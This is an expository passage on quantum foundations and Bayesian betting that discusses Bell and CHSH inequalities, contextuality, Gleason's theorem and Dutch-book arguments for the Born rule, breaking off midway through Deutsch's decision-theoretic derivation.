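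In the standard loop of four measurements, a source sends one qubit of a pair to Alice and the other to Bob, two physicists in distant laboratories. Alice measures either A₀ or A₁, and Bob measures either B₀ or B₁. Each result is +1 or −1. Alice's two measurements do not commute, and neither do Bob's, but each of hers commutes with each of his. Alice and Bob can therefore collect an ordinary joint distribution for each pair of one A and one B measurement. Does a single joint distribution over all four variables have these four distributions as its marginals?

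Consider four statements:

- A₀ equals B₀.
- A₀ equals B₁.
- A₁ equals B₀.
- A₁ differs from B₁.

If the first three statements are true, all four variables are equal and the last statement is false, so at most three can be true together. A joint distribution is a set of weights on the sixteen combinations of values, so the probabilities it gives the four statements add up to at most 3.

John Bell published the first inequality of this kind for quantum experiments in 1964. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt gave the version above in 1969, known as CHSH. They wrote it with averages of products:

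S = ⟨A₀B₀⟩ + ⟨A₀B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₀⟩ − ⟨A₁B₁⟩.

For any combination of values, the sum is A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁). One bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the sum is 2 or −2 and its average S lies between −2 and 2. The probabilities of the four statements add up to (S + 4)/2, so S = 2 gives a total of 3.

Quantum theory exceeds this bound, for example with the singlet, the two-qubit state (up, down) − (down, up), divided by √2. If Alice and Bob each measure one qubit, the average product of their results is minus the cosine of the angle between their measurement directions. In the settings given by *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026), Alice measures along two perpendicular directions, such as Z and X, and Bob measures along two diagonals in the same plane. The first three averages are then 1/√2 and the fourth is −1/√2, so S = 2√2, or about 2.83. Each of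 the four statements has probability 0.854, and these probabilities add up to 3.41.

An agent who accepts these numbers prices a $1 ticket on each statement at $0.854, or $3.41 for the set. If one pair of qubits could settle all four tickets, at most three would pay, and she would lose at least 41 cents by buying the set. But Alice and Bob can each make only one of their two measurements, so they settle one ticket and refund the other three, and her prices are coherent. By the test that Fuchs and Schack proposed for unmeasured outcomes, an agent with these prices does not think all four results exist before anyone measures them.

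### Fine's theorem

As shown above, S cannot exceed 2 if a joint distribution exists. The minus sign can stand in front of any of the four averages, and each version must lie between −2 and 2, which gives eight inequalities. In 1982 Arthur Fine proved the converse, that if all eight hold, one distribution over A₀, A₁, B₀ and B₁ reproduces all four observed tables.

Halliwell (2014), in *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem*, makes the converse easier to see with a classical model devised by Asher Peres. An object splits into two pieces that spin in opposite directions around a random axis. Alice and Bob each pick one of two directions and record only the sign of the spin along it. The axis determines all four possible signs, so they have a joint distribution. The average product of Alice's and Bob's signs depends only on the angle between their directions. Halliwell shows that one can choose four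 directions to match any four averages that satisfy the inequalities, provided each single result is as likely to be +1 as −1. The paper's second proof uses only algebra.

Fine's theorem also assumes that the totals agree, so that Alice's probabilities for A₀ are the same whichever measurement Bob makes. *Contextuality, Complementarity, Signaling, and Bell tests* (2022) stresses this condition. It also notes that George Boole studied inequalities of this type in 1862 as conditions for a joint distribution to exist, in work unrelated to particles or distance.

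Requiring only that the totals agree is much weaker than requiring a joint distribution. Polson and colleagues compare three nested sets of correlations. With a joint distribution, S is at most 2. With any quantum state, S is at most 2√2, a limit due to Boris Tsirelson. If the totals only have to agree, S can be 4, and the four statements above can all be certain. An agent could then price all four tickets at a full dollar without violating ordinary coherence. Quantum theory's rule for linking separate experiments is therefore looser than requiring a joint distribution but stricter than requiring consistency alone.

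Wolf, Perez-Garcia and Fernandez (2009), in *Measurements incompatible in Quantum Theory cannot be measured jointly in any other local theory*, proved that Alice's two measurements, each with two outcomes, have no parent measurement exactly when some shared state and some choice of measurements for Bob give a CHSH value S above 2. For Z and X with sharpness μ, the largest S is 2√2 μ, which exceeds 2 when μ is above 1/√2, the threshold Busch had found.

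Suppose a future theory agreed with quantum statistics but let Alice read both of her sharp results, A₀ and A₁, at once. She and Bob could then collect the distribution of A₀, A₁ and B₀ in some runs and that of A₀, A₁ and B₁ in others. If they multiplied the two and divided by the distribution of A₀ and A₁, they would get a joint distribution for all four variables, so S could not exceed 2, as it does in quantum theory. This argument fails only if Bob's choice changes the distribution of Alice's results, in which case he could send her messages faster than light.

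A particular experiment can still fail to show that a parent is missing. *EPR-Bell Tests with Unsharp Observables and Relativistic Quantum Measurement* blurs the measurements on both sides. If all four measurements have a sharpness of 0.8, the singlet and the settings above give S = 0.8² × 2.83 = 1.81. This is below 2, so by Fine's theorem one joint distribution fits all four tables, even though neither Alice's pair nor Bob's has a parent.

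### Bell tests and what they leave open

In *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023) tested the inequality with two qubits made from electrical circuits. The qubits were 30 metres apart, joined by a waveguide cooled to a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero. In each trial the team entangled the qubits, let random number generators choose the two measurements, and finished reading both results before light could cross the gap, which takes about 100 nanoseconds. They counted every trial, and their statistical analysis did not assume that the trials were independent. Over more than a million trials S was 2.0747 ± 0.0033, so the probabilities of the four statements add up to 3.037. The P value, the probability of so large an excess if S could not exceed 2, was below 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

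Experiments with light can reach larger values of S with an extra assumption. The test in *Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints* (2026) gave S = 2.583 ± 0.002 from about 1.9 million coincidences. It left out events in which a detector failed to click, so its conclusion depends on the recorded events being a fair sample. Because of this assumption, the smaller excess reported by Storz and colleagues is stronger evidence.

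These experiments rule out *local hidden variables*. Hidden variables are facts about a system that the quantum state leaves out and that would determine measurement results, or at least improve predictions of them. Del Santo and Gisin list two assumptions behind the CHSH bound. Locality means that, given the hidden variables, Alice's result does not depend on what Bob measures or finds. Freedom of choice means that the measurement settings are statistically independent of the hidden variables. Hidden variables remain possible if either assumption is dropped.

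Few physicists give up freedom of choice, since the random number generators would then have to be correlated with the hidden properties of the qubits they are about to test. Giving up locality is more common, and David Bohm's 1952 theory does so explicitly. In this theory, every particle always has a definite position, and the quantum wave steers it. When two particles are entangled, the velocity of one depends on where the other is at that moment, however far away. Models with influences that travel faster than light but at a finite speed would be harder to defend, because Del Santo and Gisin show how to test them against the ban on signalling.

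### Nine observables in a square

Bell's argument needs a special state, and its locality assumption is physically motivated only for separated systems. In 1967, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker asked whether a single system could have a definite value for every measurement, which the measurement would reveal. They required these values to be noncontextual, meaning that the value for an outcome would not depend on which other outcomes the measurement distinguishes.

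According to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), arguably the simplest case is a square of nine two-valued observables that Asher Peres and David Mermin devised around 1990. It uses two qubits, and their state plays no role. X₁ is the X observable of the first qubit, Z₂ is the Z observable of the second, and X₁Z₂ is their product.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Product of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
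| Row 1 | X₁ | X₂ | X₁X₂ | +1 |
| Row 2 | Z₂ | Z₁ | Z₁Z₂ | +1 |
| Row 3 | X₁Z₂ | Z₁X₂ | Y₁Y₂ | +1 |
| Product of the column | +1 | +1 | −1 | |

The three observables in any row or column commute, so one measurement can give all three values. Observables that act on different qubits always commute. In row 3, X₁Z₂ and Z₁X₂ also commute, because swapping the order of X and Z reverses the sign once for each qubit, and the two reversals cancel.

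In row 1, row 2, column 1 and column 2, the third observable is the product of the other two. Multiplying all three therefore uses each factor twice. X and Z both square to the identity, so each of these four products is +1.

The other two lines both contain Y₁Y₂, and their products follow from XZ = −iY and ZX = iY. In row 3, X₁Z₂ times Z₁X₂ is (X₁Z₁)(Z₂X₂) = (−iY₁)(iY₂) = Y₁Y₂. Multiplying by the remaining Y₁Y₂ gives +1. In column 3, X₁X₂ times Z₁Z₂ is (X₁Z₁)(X₂Z₂) = (−iY₁)(−iY₂) = −Y₁Y₂. Multiplying by Y₁Y₂ gives −1. The signs differ only because the factors on the second qubit are in the opposite order. Since these relations hold between the operators, quantum theory predicts all six products with certainty for every state of the two qubits.

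No way of writing +1 or −1 in each cell makes all six products come out right. The product of all nine cells would have to be +1, because it equals the product of the three row products, and also −1, because it equals the product of the three column products. The best of the 512 ways of filling the square get five of the six products right. A joint distribution over the nine values could reproduce the predictions only by putting all its weight on assignments that get all six right, so no such distribution exists.

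The general result is the Kochen–Specker theorem. For any quantum system with three or more levels, it is impossible to assign every projection the value 1 or 0 so that exactly one outcome in each context has the value 1 and each projection keeps its value in every context it belongs to. The square proves this for four levels. Jerger, Reshitnyk and colleagues (2016), in *Contextuality without nonlocality in a superconducting quantum system*, point out that a single three-level system is enough to test noncontextual models, with no entangled partner. The theorem does not apply to a single qubit, because each sharp outcome is paired with only one alternative, as up is with down, so no two contexts overlap. Although the theorem rules out noncontextual values, the Born rule's probabilities are noncontextual. Gleason's theorem, in the next section, derives the rule from this property.

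How to test the theorem in a laboratory is more controversial. One proposal adds the products of the first five lines and subtracts the product of column 3. Quantum theory gives 6, and noncontextual values give at most 4. *Deriving robust noncontextuality inequalities from algebraic proofs of the Kochen-Specker theorem* (2017) objects that any nine measurements that satisfy the relations of the square must give 6 as a matter of logic, so a result above 4 does not distinguish between the two kinds of theory. This objection challenges the claim that the published experiments refute noncontextual models, but it does not affect the mathematical theorem.

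Contextual hidden variables remain possible, as *Classical systems can be contextual too* (2013) points out. *Quantum Contextuality in the Mermin-Peres Square* (La Cour, 2021) constructs an explicit model that reproduces every quantum prediction for the square. In that model, the measuring device may change the hidden state before the result appears, in a way that depends on the device. The value for X₁X₂ can then depend on whether the device measures row 1 or column 3, so the argument from the nine cells no longer applies.

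Bohm's theory is contextual in a similar way. Suppose a particle whose spin is an equal superposition of up and down passes through a magnet that deflects up particles upwards and down particles downwards. In the simplest arrangement, a particle that starts in the upper half of the beam leaves upwards and counts as up. If the experimenter reverses the magnet, the same particle, starting from the same point, still leaves upwards but now counts as down. The result depends on both the particle and the magnet, and only position has a value before the measurement.

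On Bohm's account, quantum probabilities are ordinary uncertainty about where the particles started, with a single joint distribution over their positions. A Bayesian who adopts this account needs no extension of probability theory. But she must accept influences that act instantly across any distance and assume that the starting positions follow the Born rule's distribution, since the equations of motion preserve that distribution but don't require it.

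## Why should a rational bettor obey the Born rule?

An agent who prices a bet on Z up at $0.75 and a bet on X plus at $0.99 breaks the Born rule, but no bookie can make her lose for certain, because one qubit can settle only one of the two bets. Treating the Born rule as a norm of rational betting, on a par with the sum rule, therefore requires some other argument against her. Most attempts start from a theorem that Andrew Gleason proved in 1957. George Mackey had asked whether the Born rule was the only way to assign probabilities to quantum measurements, and Gleason found that it is, with one exception.

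### Gleason's theorem

A sharp measurement that separates all d levels of a quantum system corresponds to d perpendicular lines through the origin of a d-dimensional space, one line per outcome. Suppose an agent gives every line in the space a probability, and three conditions hold:

- No probability is negative.
- The probabilities of any d mutually perpendicular lines sum to 1.
- d is at least 3.

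Then there is exactly one density operator ρ for which the probability of every line is Tr(ρE), where E is the projection onto that line. The theorem holds for both real and complex spaces, including infinite-dimensional ones.

The conditions assume a good deal. The agent's events have the structure of a Hilbert space, the vector space of quantum theory, so every line is a possible outcome and every full set of perpendicular lines is a possible measurement. Within each measurement, her probabilities obey the classical axioms. They are also noncontextual, meaning that the probability she gives a line does not depend on the other outcomes of the measurement. This assumption is easy to miss because the notation assigns a number to a line without mentioning a measurement. The conditions do not mention states or squared amplitudes, or require similar lines to have similar probabilities, but all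 of this follows from them.

A massive particle with spin 1 has three levels and makes the theorem easier to picture. Physicists can measure the square of its spin along three perpendicular axes at once, and they always find 0 on one axis and 1 on the other two. Each such measurement asks which of three perpendicular axes has the zero. By Gleason's theorem, there must be three perpendicular axes whose probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine all the others. The probability of finding the zero on any further axis is

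w₁a² + w₂b² + w₃c²,

where a, b and c are the cosines of the angles between that axis and the three special ones.

The theorem depends on overlapping contexts. The vertical axis belongs to infinitely many perpendicular triples, because the other two axes can rotate around it, so the probability of one outcome constrains the probabilities in many other measurements. The hardest step in Gleason's proof shows that in three dimensions these constraints force the probabilities to vary continuously from line to line. The probabilities therefore cannot all be 0 or 1, since they would have to jump somewhere. The Kochen–Specker theorem also excludes such noncontextual assignments.

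### The qubit exception

A qubit has no overlapping contexts, so noncontextuality imposes nothing on its sharp measurements. Each sharp outcome of a qubit corresponds to a direction in ordinary space, and the other outcome of the same measurement is the opposite direction. Let z be the height of the direction, which is 1 for up, 0 for plus and minus, and −1 for down. For a qubit in the state up, the Born rule gives an outcome the probability (1 + z)/2. Consider this rule instead:

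p = (1 + z³)/2.

The cubic rule never gives a negative probability, and opposite directions have opposite values of z, so the two probabilities in every measurement sum to 1. It matches the Born rule for up, down, plus and minus. For the direction halfway between Z and X, where z is 0.707, the Born rule gives 0.854 and the cubic rule gives 0.677. No density operator yields these numbers, because Born probabilities for a qubit are a linear function of the direction's coordinates.

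Paul Busch in 2003, and Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs, Kiran Manne and Joseph Renes in 2004, closed this gap by including generalised measurements. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2016), in *A Gleason-type theorem for any dimension*, credit Alexander Holevo with an earlier version from 1973. The agent now gives a probability to every operator that can be an outcome of a generalised measurement, and the probabilities in each measurement sum to 1. The proof is much shorter than Gleason's:

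1. Suppose a measurement has outcomes E, F and G. Someone who ignores the difference between E and F performs a measurement with outcomes E + F and G. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, and G has the same probability in each, so the probability of E + F is the sum of the probabilities of E and F.
2. If an outcome consists of n equal parts, each part has 1/n of its probability. Because no probability is negative, the same proportion holds for factors that are not fractions.
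3. The probability is therefore a linear function of the operator, and every linear function of a matrix that gives real numbers here has the form Tr(ρE). Since the probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1, ρ is a density operator.

With generalised measurements, the cubic rule leads to a sure loss. An example uses three directions 120 degrees apart in a vertical plane, one of them pointing up. Their projections, each multiplied by two-thirds, sum to the identity, so they form one measurement. The heights of the directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the cubic rule gives the projections probabilities of 1, 0.4375 and 0.4375. Multiplied by two-thirds, these become 0.667, 0.292 and 0.292, which add up to 1.25. A bookie can sell the agent a $1 ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.25 and will have to pay out only $1.

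This argument needs a stronger form of noncontextuality than Gleason's. An experimenter can also produce the operator "two-thirds of the projection for up" by rolling a die and measuring Z only if the die shows four or less. The agent must assign "up" in that procedure the same probability as one outcome of the three-way device, although the two procedures have little in common physically. Benavoli and his co-authors also object that generalised measurements are imperfect observations, since repeating one need not give the same result.

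Anyone who shares these doubts can close the gap with a second qubit instead. Two qubits have four levels, so Gleason's original theorem applies to sharp measurements on the pair. If an agent assigns noncontextual probabilities to the outcomes of all these measurements, the probabilities come from a density operator for the pair, which determines one for each qubit. She can therefore use the cubic rule only if she assigns no probabilities to joint measurements on her qubit and any other system.

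### Pitowsky's quantum gambles

Gleason's theorem is about functions on lines. To make it a theorem about rational agents, somebody has to explain why an agent's degrees of belief should meet its conditions. Pitowsky, in *Betting on the Outcomes of Measurements* (2003), does so with a game that has four stages:

1. Someone prepares a single physical system by a method known to everybody.
2. The bookie announces a finite set of incompatible measurements, and the agent bets on the outcomes of each.
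3. The bookie chooses one of the measurements and returns the money that the agent staked on the others.
4. Someone performs the chosen measurement, and the agent wins or loses her bets on it.

The agent knows how many outcomes each measurement has and which outcomes belong to more than one measurement. Pitowsky calls this knowledge the logic of the gamble. The agent does not need to know any quantum theory.

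He gives two rules for rational play. Rule 1 is that the agent's probabilities within each measurement obey the classical axioms. She does not know in advance which measurement the bookie will choose, but once he has chosen, she faces a normal set of bets, so this rule is ordinary Dutch-book coherence. Rule 2 is noncontextuality, which means that an outcome belonging to two measurements has the same probability in both.

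Together the rules have consequences even when the bookie announces only a few measurements. In one of Pitowsky's examples, which uses the spin-1 particle, the agent bets on whether the zero is on the axis A = (1, 0, 2) or the axis B = (1, 1, 0). These axes are not perpendicular, so no single measurement includes both. Six other axes connect them:

| Axes | How they are related |
|---|---|
| C₁ = (0, 1, 0) and C₂ = (2, 1, −1) | Both perpendicular to A |
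| D₁ = (0, 0, 1) and D₂ = (1, −1, 1) | Both perpendicular to B |
| G₁ = (1, 0, 0) and G₂ = (0, 1, 1) | Perpendicular to each other |
| C₁, D₁, G₁ and C₂, D₂, G₂ | Each a complete perpendicular triple |

If an agent gives A and B probabilities a and b, then each C axis has probability at most 1 − a, each D axis at most 1 − b, and the two G axes at most 1 between them. The two complete triples have a total probability of 2, so 2 ≤ 2(1 − a) + 2(1 − b) + 1, which means a + b is at most 3/2. An agent who is certain of A therefore cannot give B a probability above 1/2. Seven measurements are enough to establish this limit. If the bookie may choose any measurement, Gleason's theorem applies, and an agent who is certain of A must give B a probability of exactly 0.1, the squared cosine of the angle between A and B.

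Rule 1 is hard to dispute for anyone who accepts de Finetti's argument. Rule 2 is the weak point, and Pitowsky himself writes that it is "not so much a rule of rationality". Suppose an agent prices "the zero is on the vertical axis" at $0.50 if the other two axes point north and east, but at $0.20 if they point north-east and south-east. A bookie would like to sell her the ticket at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one. If both bets stood, she would lose 30 cents whatever happened. Under the rules of the gamble, only one stands:

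| The bookie measures vertical with | Her bet that stands | Zero on vertical | Zero elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and east | Bought at $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| North-east and south-east | Sold at $0.20 | −$0.80 | +$0.20 |

The agent may win or lose in either case, so there is no Dutch book against her. Pitowsky concedes this and argues for Rule 2 in another way. He asks why she gives the vertical outcome two probabilities if she thinks it is the same event in both measurements. She might reply that each probability is conditional on the measurement the bookie chooses. But ordinary conditional probabilities require a single Boolean algebra that contains all the outcomes, and by the Kochen–Specker theorem, no such algebra preserves the relations between the outcomes in a rich enough gamble. She can restore the algebra by adding hidden outcomes that measurements never reveal, but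 Pitowsky compares her to someone who thinks a coin has a third side, "belly", which never shows because tossing the coin prevents it. A bookie cannot make a Dutch book against someone with this belief either, but Pitowsky still calls it less than rational.

It is unfair to compare the agent in the table to the believer in the third side. He offers the same odds on heads and tails as everyone else, so his mistake is in his theory of coins, not his bets. Her odds are unusual, but people often have good reasons for odds that vary with the arrangement. In the urn described earlier, the chance of drawing a blue ball was 3/4 under one replacement rule and 1/4 under the other, and it is rational to assign different odds in the two cases.

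Pitowsky's answer would be that the two urn draws are different events, while the two vertical outcomes are the same event. This answer depends on what "the same" means. He admits that physicists normally count two procedures as measurements of the same quantity if they give the same probabilities for every preparation. On that definition Rule 2 is automatically true, but the agent cannot know the logic of the gamble until she knows the probabilities. He avoids this circularity by taking the identity of the outcomes as given, as classical probability theory does with its events, and suggests imagining that the same dial displays the result in both measurements. But a shared dial does not establish that the outcomes are the same, because its reading might depend on which other instruments are running.

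### What a Dutch book can reach

Caves and colleagues use much the same premises: the Hilbert-space structure of measurements, Dutch-book coherence within each one, and noncontextuality. They write that "Gleason's theorem can be regarded as the greatest triumph of Bayesian reasoning", because Bayesians have always looked for ways to turn information into definite probabilities. Classically, coherence fixes a probability only when the agent is certain, and then only at 0 or 1. In quantum theory, certainty about one outcome also fixes the probabilities for all other measurements. Suppose an agent is sure that any measurement with ψ among its outcomes will give ψ, and she has to price a ticket that pays $1 if it does. If her price is below $1, she has to sell the ticket at that price and is sure she will lose money. *Conditions for compatibility of quantum state assignments* defines Dutch-book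 inconsistency this way, as a loss on every outcome the agent considers possible. So she prices the ticket at $1, and the only density operator that gives ψ a probability of 1 is the one for ψ itself, which determines her other probabilities.

The threat of a loss fixes only the price of the ticket on ψ. If an agent prices that ticket at $1 but prices a ticket on Z up at $0.60, when the Born rule gives 0.75, no density operator matches her prices, yet a bookie cannot exploit her. The argument extends from ψ to the other measurements by assuming noncontextual probabilities and applying Gleason's theorem. Caves and his co-authors acknowledge this and describe the result as a case in which laws of nature restrict degrees of belief.

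Wroński and Godziszewski (2016), in *Dutch Books and nonclassical probability spaces*, show how general the problem is. They start from a proposal by Benjamin Feintzeig, who wanted probability spaces that are immune to Dutch books but have no classical extension, meaning that no ordinary probability distribution reproduces them. They prove that if the bookie settles every bet at once, a finite space of the type he used permits a Dutch book exactly when it has no classical extension, so no such space can have both properties. The four CHSH tickets of the previous section are similar, because their buyer would be certain to lose if one pair of qubits could settle them all.

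But nobody can settle bets on incompatible measurements together. Wroński and Godziszewski therefore treat each bet as conditional on its measurement, as Pitowsky does, with the stake returned if that measurement is not performed. A Dutch book would then have to guarantee a loss on whichever measurement takes place. This is impossible because the agent's probabilities within each measurement are classical, so no quantum probability assignment permits a Dutch book. The Born rule is therefore coherent, but this gives no reason to prefer it. The proof uses only the classical axioms within each measurement, so it applies equally to the cubic rule and to the agent with two prices for the vertical axis.

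Whether a Dutch book argument supports the Born rule depends on how the bookie settles the bets. If he settles them all with ordinary payoffs, following the Born rule can lead to a sure loss. If he calls off the bets he cannot settle, too many other rules also avoid a sure loss. Other philosophers have raised related doubts. *Two Forms of Inconsistency in Quantum Foundations* (2017) examines an argument by Feintzeig and Samuel Fletcher that Dutch books rule out subjective probabilities in certain hidden-variable theories, and finds that the argument depends on which probabilities one assigns to events given the hidden facts. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński, in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books* (2022), conclude that the usual notions of bets and Dutch books are "of doubtful use" outside classical logic. A Dutch book argument that singles out the Born rule needs some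 other method of settling bets.

### Gambles as matrices

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2016), in *Quantum mechanics*, supply one. Their starting point is a version of Bayesian theory, due to Peter Williams and Peter Walley, that begins with the gambles an agent accepts and derives her probabilities from them. A classical gamble on a coin is a pair of payoffs, such as a win of $0.80 on heads and a loss of $0.20 on tails. The agent has to follow four rules:

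- She accepts any gamble that might gain her something and cannot lose.
- She refuses any gamble that cannot gain her anything.
- If she accepts a gamble, she accepts it at any larger or smaller stake.
- If she accepts two gambles, she accepts them together.

Suppose the bettor accepts two gambles on a coin toss. One wins her 1 on heads and loses her 2 on tails, and the other loses her 2 on heads and wins her 1 on tails. At half stakes, the two together lose her 0.50 whichever side lands up, so she has broken the rules of rational betting. Probabilities come from the dual of the set of gambles she accepts, which consists of the distributions under which none of those gambles has a negative expected value.

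In the quantum version, a gamble is a Hermitian matrix G, a matrix equal to its own conjugate transpose. When someone measures the system, the agent's payoff for each outcome is the corresponding diagonal entry of G in the measurement basis. A positive matrix has no negative diagonal entries in any basis, so by the first rule she must accept every positive matrix other than zero. Duality applies again, and the dual of the set of gambles she accepts consists of the matrices ρ for which Tr(ρG) is never negative when she accepts G. She accepts every projection E, so Tr(ρE) is never negative, which makes ρ positive. The identity matrix pays a sure dollar and must be worth a dollar, so ρ has trace 1 and is therefore a density operator.

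An agent who knows nothing accepts only positive matrices as gambles, which leaves every density operator open to her. An agent who accepts as many gambles as the rules allow is left with exactly one density operator, ρ. The most she will pay for a ticket on E is then Tr(ρE), which is the Born rule. The argument does not explicitly assume noncontextuality, and it works for a single qubit. Benavoli and his co-authors summarize their result with the slogan "quantum mechanics is the Bayesian theory in the complex numbers".

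The agent who prices Z up at $0.75 and X plus at $0.99 now loses for certain. Let a bookie sell her one ticket on Z up and two on X plus for $2.73 in all. The matrix for the three tickets is the projection for up plus twice the projection for plus. Its largest eigenvalue is 3/2 + √5/2, or about 2.618, so she cannot receive more than $2.62 in any measurement, and she loses at least 11 cents. Under Pitowsky's rules, the same purchases can make her a profit:

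| Result | Pitowsky: other bets refunded | Matrix payoffs: all bets stand |
|---|---|---|
| Z up | +$0.25 | −$0.73 |
| Z down | −$0.75 | −$1.73 |
| X plus | +$0.02 | −$0.23 |
| X minus | −$1.98 | −$2.23 |

The two columns differ because of what happens to a ticket when someone performs a different measurement. Under the matrix rule, a ticket on Z up still pays if the bookie measures X. In the X basis, both diagonal entries of the projection for up are 1/2, so the ticket pays $0.50 whether the result is plus or minus. One half is also the Born probability of up in either of those states. In general, if a measurement leaves the system in a state φ, the matrix rule makes a ticket on any outcome E pay the Born probability of E in φ. The payoffs therefore already contain the squared amplitudes, and the four rules extend them to mixtures. Pitowsky's agent has no reason to accept every positive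 matrix, because she might lose on some of them.

In the paper on the Gleason-type theorem, Benavoli and his co-authors apply the same method to rules for a qubit that use only the probabilities 0 and 1, and judge them irrational. These rules meet both of Gleason's conditions on the probabilities and fail only his condition on the dimension d. For example, an agent whose rule makes both Z up and X plus certain pays $2 for the two tickets. Their matrix has a largest eigenvalue of 1.707, so under the matrix payoffs she loses at least 29 cents. With real measurements and refunds, however, she could know the qubit's hidden variables and win every bet. Hidden-variable models of a single qubit exist, and they reproduce the Born rule when averaged over the hidden variables. Her beliefs may well be false, but the argument gives no independent reason to call them inconsistent.

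A defender can answer that every Bayesian argument assumes some space of gambles. De Finetti's bookie needs a list of possible results before he can offer bets on a horse race, and quantum theory simply has a different space. Benavoli and his co-authors argue similarly that self-consistency is more basic than any axioms for probabilities, and so is a better guide to extending probability theory. This reply supports their claim that quantum theory is self-consistent, since nobody who bets by it can be a sure loser. But a horse race settles every bet on de Finetti's list, whereas no laboratory pays 50 cents on a bet that Z is up after measuring X.

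Steeger (2017), in *Betting on Quantum Objects*, interprets the fractional payoffs. His bookie is an imaginary being who knows a system's state before anyone measures it. Some philosophers hold that quantum objects have vague properties, so that "the spin is up" can be three-quarters true, much as "he is bald" can be partly true of a man with some hair left. If a ticket pays in proportion to how true its proposition is, a ticket on Z up pays $0.75 when the qubit is in the state ψ. Steeger proves that, with such payoffs, the Born-rule probabilities are exactly the ones that avoid Dutch books, for any finite number of levels. His proof uses the fact that an agent's prices avoid a sure loss exactly when they are an average of the payoffs in the possible situations, or a limit of such averages. Here the situations are the pure states, and averages of pure states are density operators.

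Steeger also tries other payoffs, and his results confirm that whether the Born rule protects a bettor depends on them. On an older view, a system has a definite value for a quantity only when the Born rule gives one result a probability of 1. Suppose a ticket on an indefinite property pays a fixed amount c. Steeger considers an entangled pair of electrons and tickets on two outcomes to which the Born rule gives probabilities 3/8 and 1/8. In every state that the agent's other beliefs leave open, both tickets pay the same, so she overpays for one or undersells the other. A bookie who adds suitable side bets can then make a Dutch book against her, although she follows the Born rule. Steeger also shows that Born-rule agents are safe against a human bookie who can settle bets only on measurements that take place, but he does not show that only they are safe.

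### Ranking outcomes instead of pricing them

An argument about rationality need not involve money. In *A Subjective Approach to Quantum Probability*, Lehrer and Shmaya suppose only that an agent can say which of two subspaces is more likely, for instance by preferring to bet on one of them. David Deutsch's argument from preferences instead has the agent attach values to measurement outcomes. Lehrer and Shmaya assume that no subspace is less likely than the impossible event, and that if two subspaces are both orthogonal to a third, adding the third to each does not change which is more likely. They also assume that if B is more likely than A, then "not B" is less likely than "not A". This last condition follows from the others in classical probability but not in the quantum case.

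Suppose the agent is also certain of one line, meaning she considers it as likely as the whole space. Lehrer and Shmaya prove that, in real spaces and under a technical condition that lets numbers represent the ranking, she ranks all subspaces by the Born rule for that line's pure state. Their general theorem covers agents who are not certain of any line, but it needs a stronger "cancelation condition" that they admit is difficult to justify.

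Part of their achievement is that they assume only a ranking, with no numbers. For a single qubit, however, a ranking may not be enough to single out the Born rule. In the state up, the Born rule and the cubic rule both rise steadily with z, so they rank the qubit's outcomes in the same order. The agent also ranks subspaces without regard to the measurement they belong to, so she cannot express the opinion that the vertical axis is more likely to have the zero in one arrangement than in another. The framework therefore assumes noncontextuality from the start.

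### Evidence for noncontextual odds

Most people still have good physical reasons to offer the same odds in every context. In a Bell test, Alice's result for A₀ belongs to two contexts, one for each measurement Bob can choose. If its probability depended on his choice, he could signal faster than light. Anyone who thinks such signals are impossible therefore has to use noncontextual probabilities for separated systems.

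The argument does not cover a single spin-1 particle, but an experiment can provide evidence about that case. A laboratory can prepare many particles in the same way, measure some along the vertical, north and east axes and others along the vertical and the two diagonals, and compare how often the zero is on the vertical axis. An agent who starts with prices of $0.50 and $0.20 can be coherent. If quantum theory is right and she updates on enough of these results, her two prices will normally converge. On this account, Rule 2 is a well-supported belief about the world that a rational person may lack. Pitowsky comes close to this view when he describes realism about the structure of quantum gambles as the metaphysical assumption behind his approach.

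Bohm's theory, in which results depend on the context, shows that a rational person can also doubt it. Pitowsky points out that a believer in the theory nevertheless offers the same odds as everyone else, because she doesn't know the particle's starting position, and the dependence on context disappears once she averages over positions with the Born rule's distribution. Antony Valentini, however, has proposed that this distribution is only an equilibrium, from which some systems might depart. Pitowsky accepts that a follower of Valentini may sometimes bet against the rules of quantum theory. She could price the vertical outcome differently in the two arrangements, and only experiments on such a system could show whether she was right.

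## Can the Born rule be derived from preferences without assuming probability?

The arguments in the previous section derive a density operator from an agent's prices or rankings. David Deutsch's *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999) instead starts with a player who knows the quantum state and has preferences among bets on measurement results, but has no concept of probability. Deutsch argues that if her preferences are rational, she will bet exactly as if the Born rule gave the chances.

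### The value of a game

Suppose Z is measured on a qubit in the state √(2/3) up + √(1/3) down, and a player receives 10 if the result is up and 40 if it is down. These payoffs are in units of utility, which measure how much each payoff is worth to her, because twice as much money may not be worth twice as much to her. The *value* of the game is the certain payoff she would find exactly as good as playing. Someone who accepts the Born rule would calculate this value as 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 40 = 20. Deutsch has to derive 20 without assuming that the results have probabilities or that rational people value a game by its average payoff.

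He uses the part of quantum theory that does not mention probability, including the rule that a qubit in the state up always gives up when someone measures Z. From decision theory he takes four principles:

- Transitivity: a player who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Additivity: receiving payoffs x and y separately is as good as receiving x + y at once.
- Substitutability: replacing part of a game with another game of equal value does not change the value of the whole.
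- The zero-sum rule: if one player always wins what the other loses, the values of the game to the two of them add up to zero.

In ordinary decision theory, the zero-sum rule follows from a fact about averages. Deutsch makes it an axiom because it relates only the values of games.

### Two equal amplitudes

Deutsch calls the result for two equal amplitudes pivotal. Suppose for now that up and down each have amplitude 1/√2 and the payoffs are still 10 and 40. Let V be the value of this game.

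1. Take 50 off both payoffs. By additivity, the value falls to V − 50. The game now pays −40 on up and −10 on down.
2. Go back to the original game and let the player be the banker, who pays out whatever the other player wins. By the zero-sum rule, this role is worth −V to her. It pays −10 on up and −40 on down.
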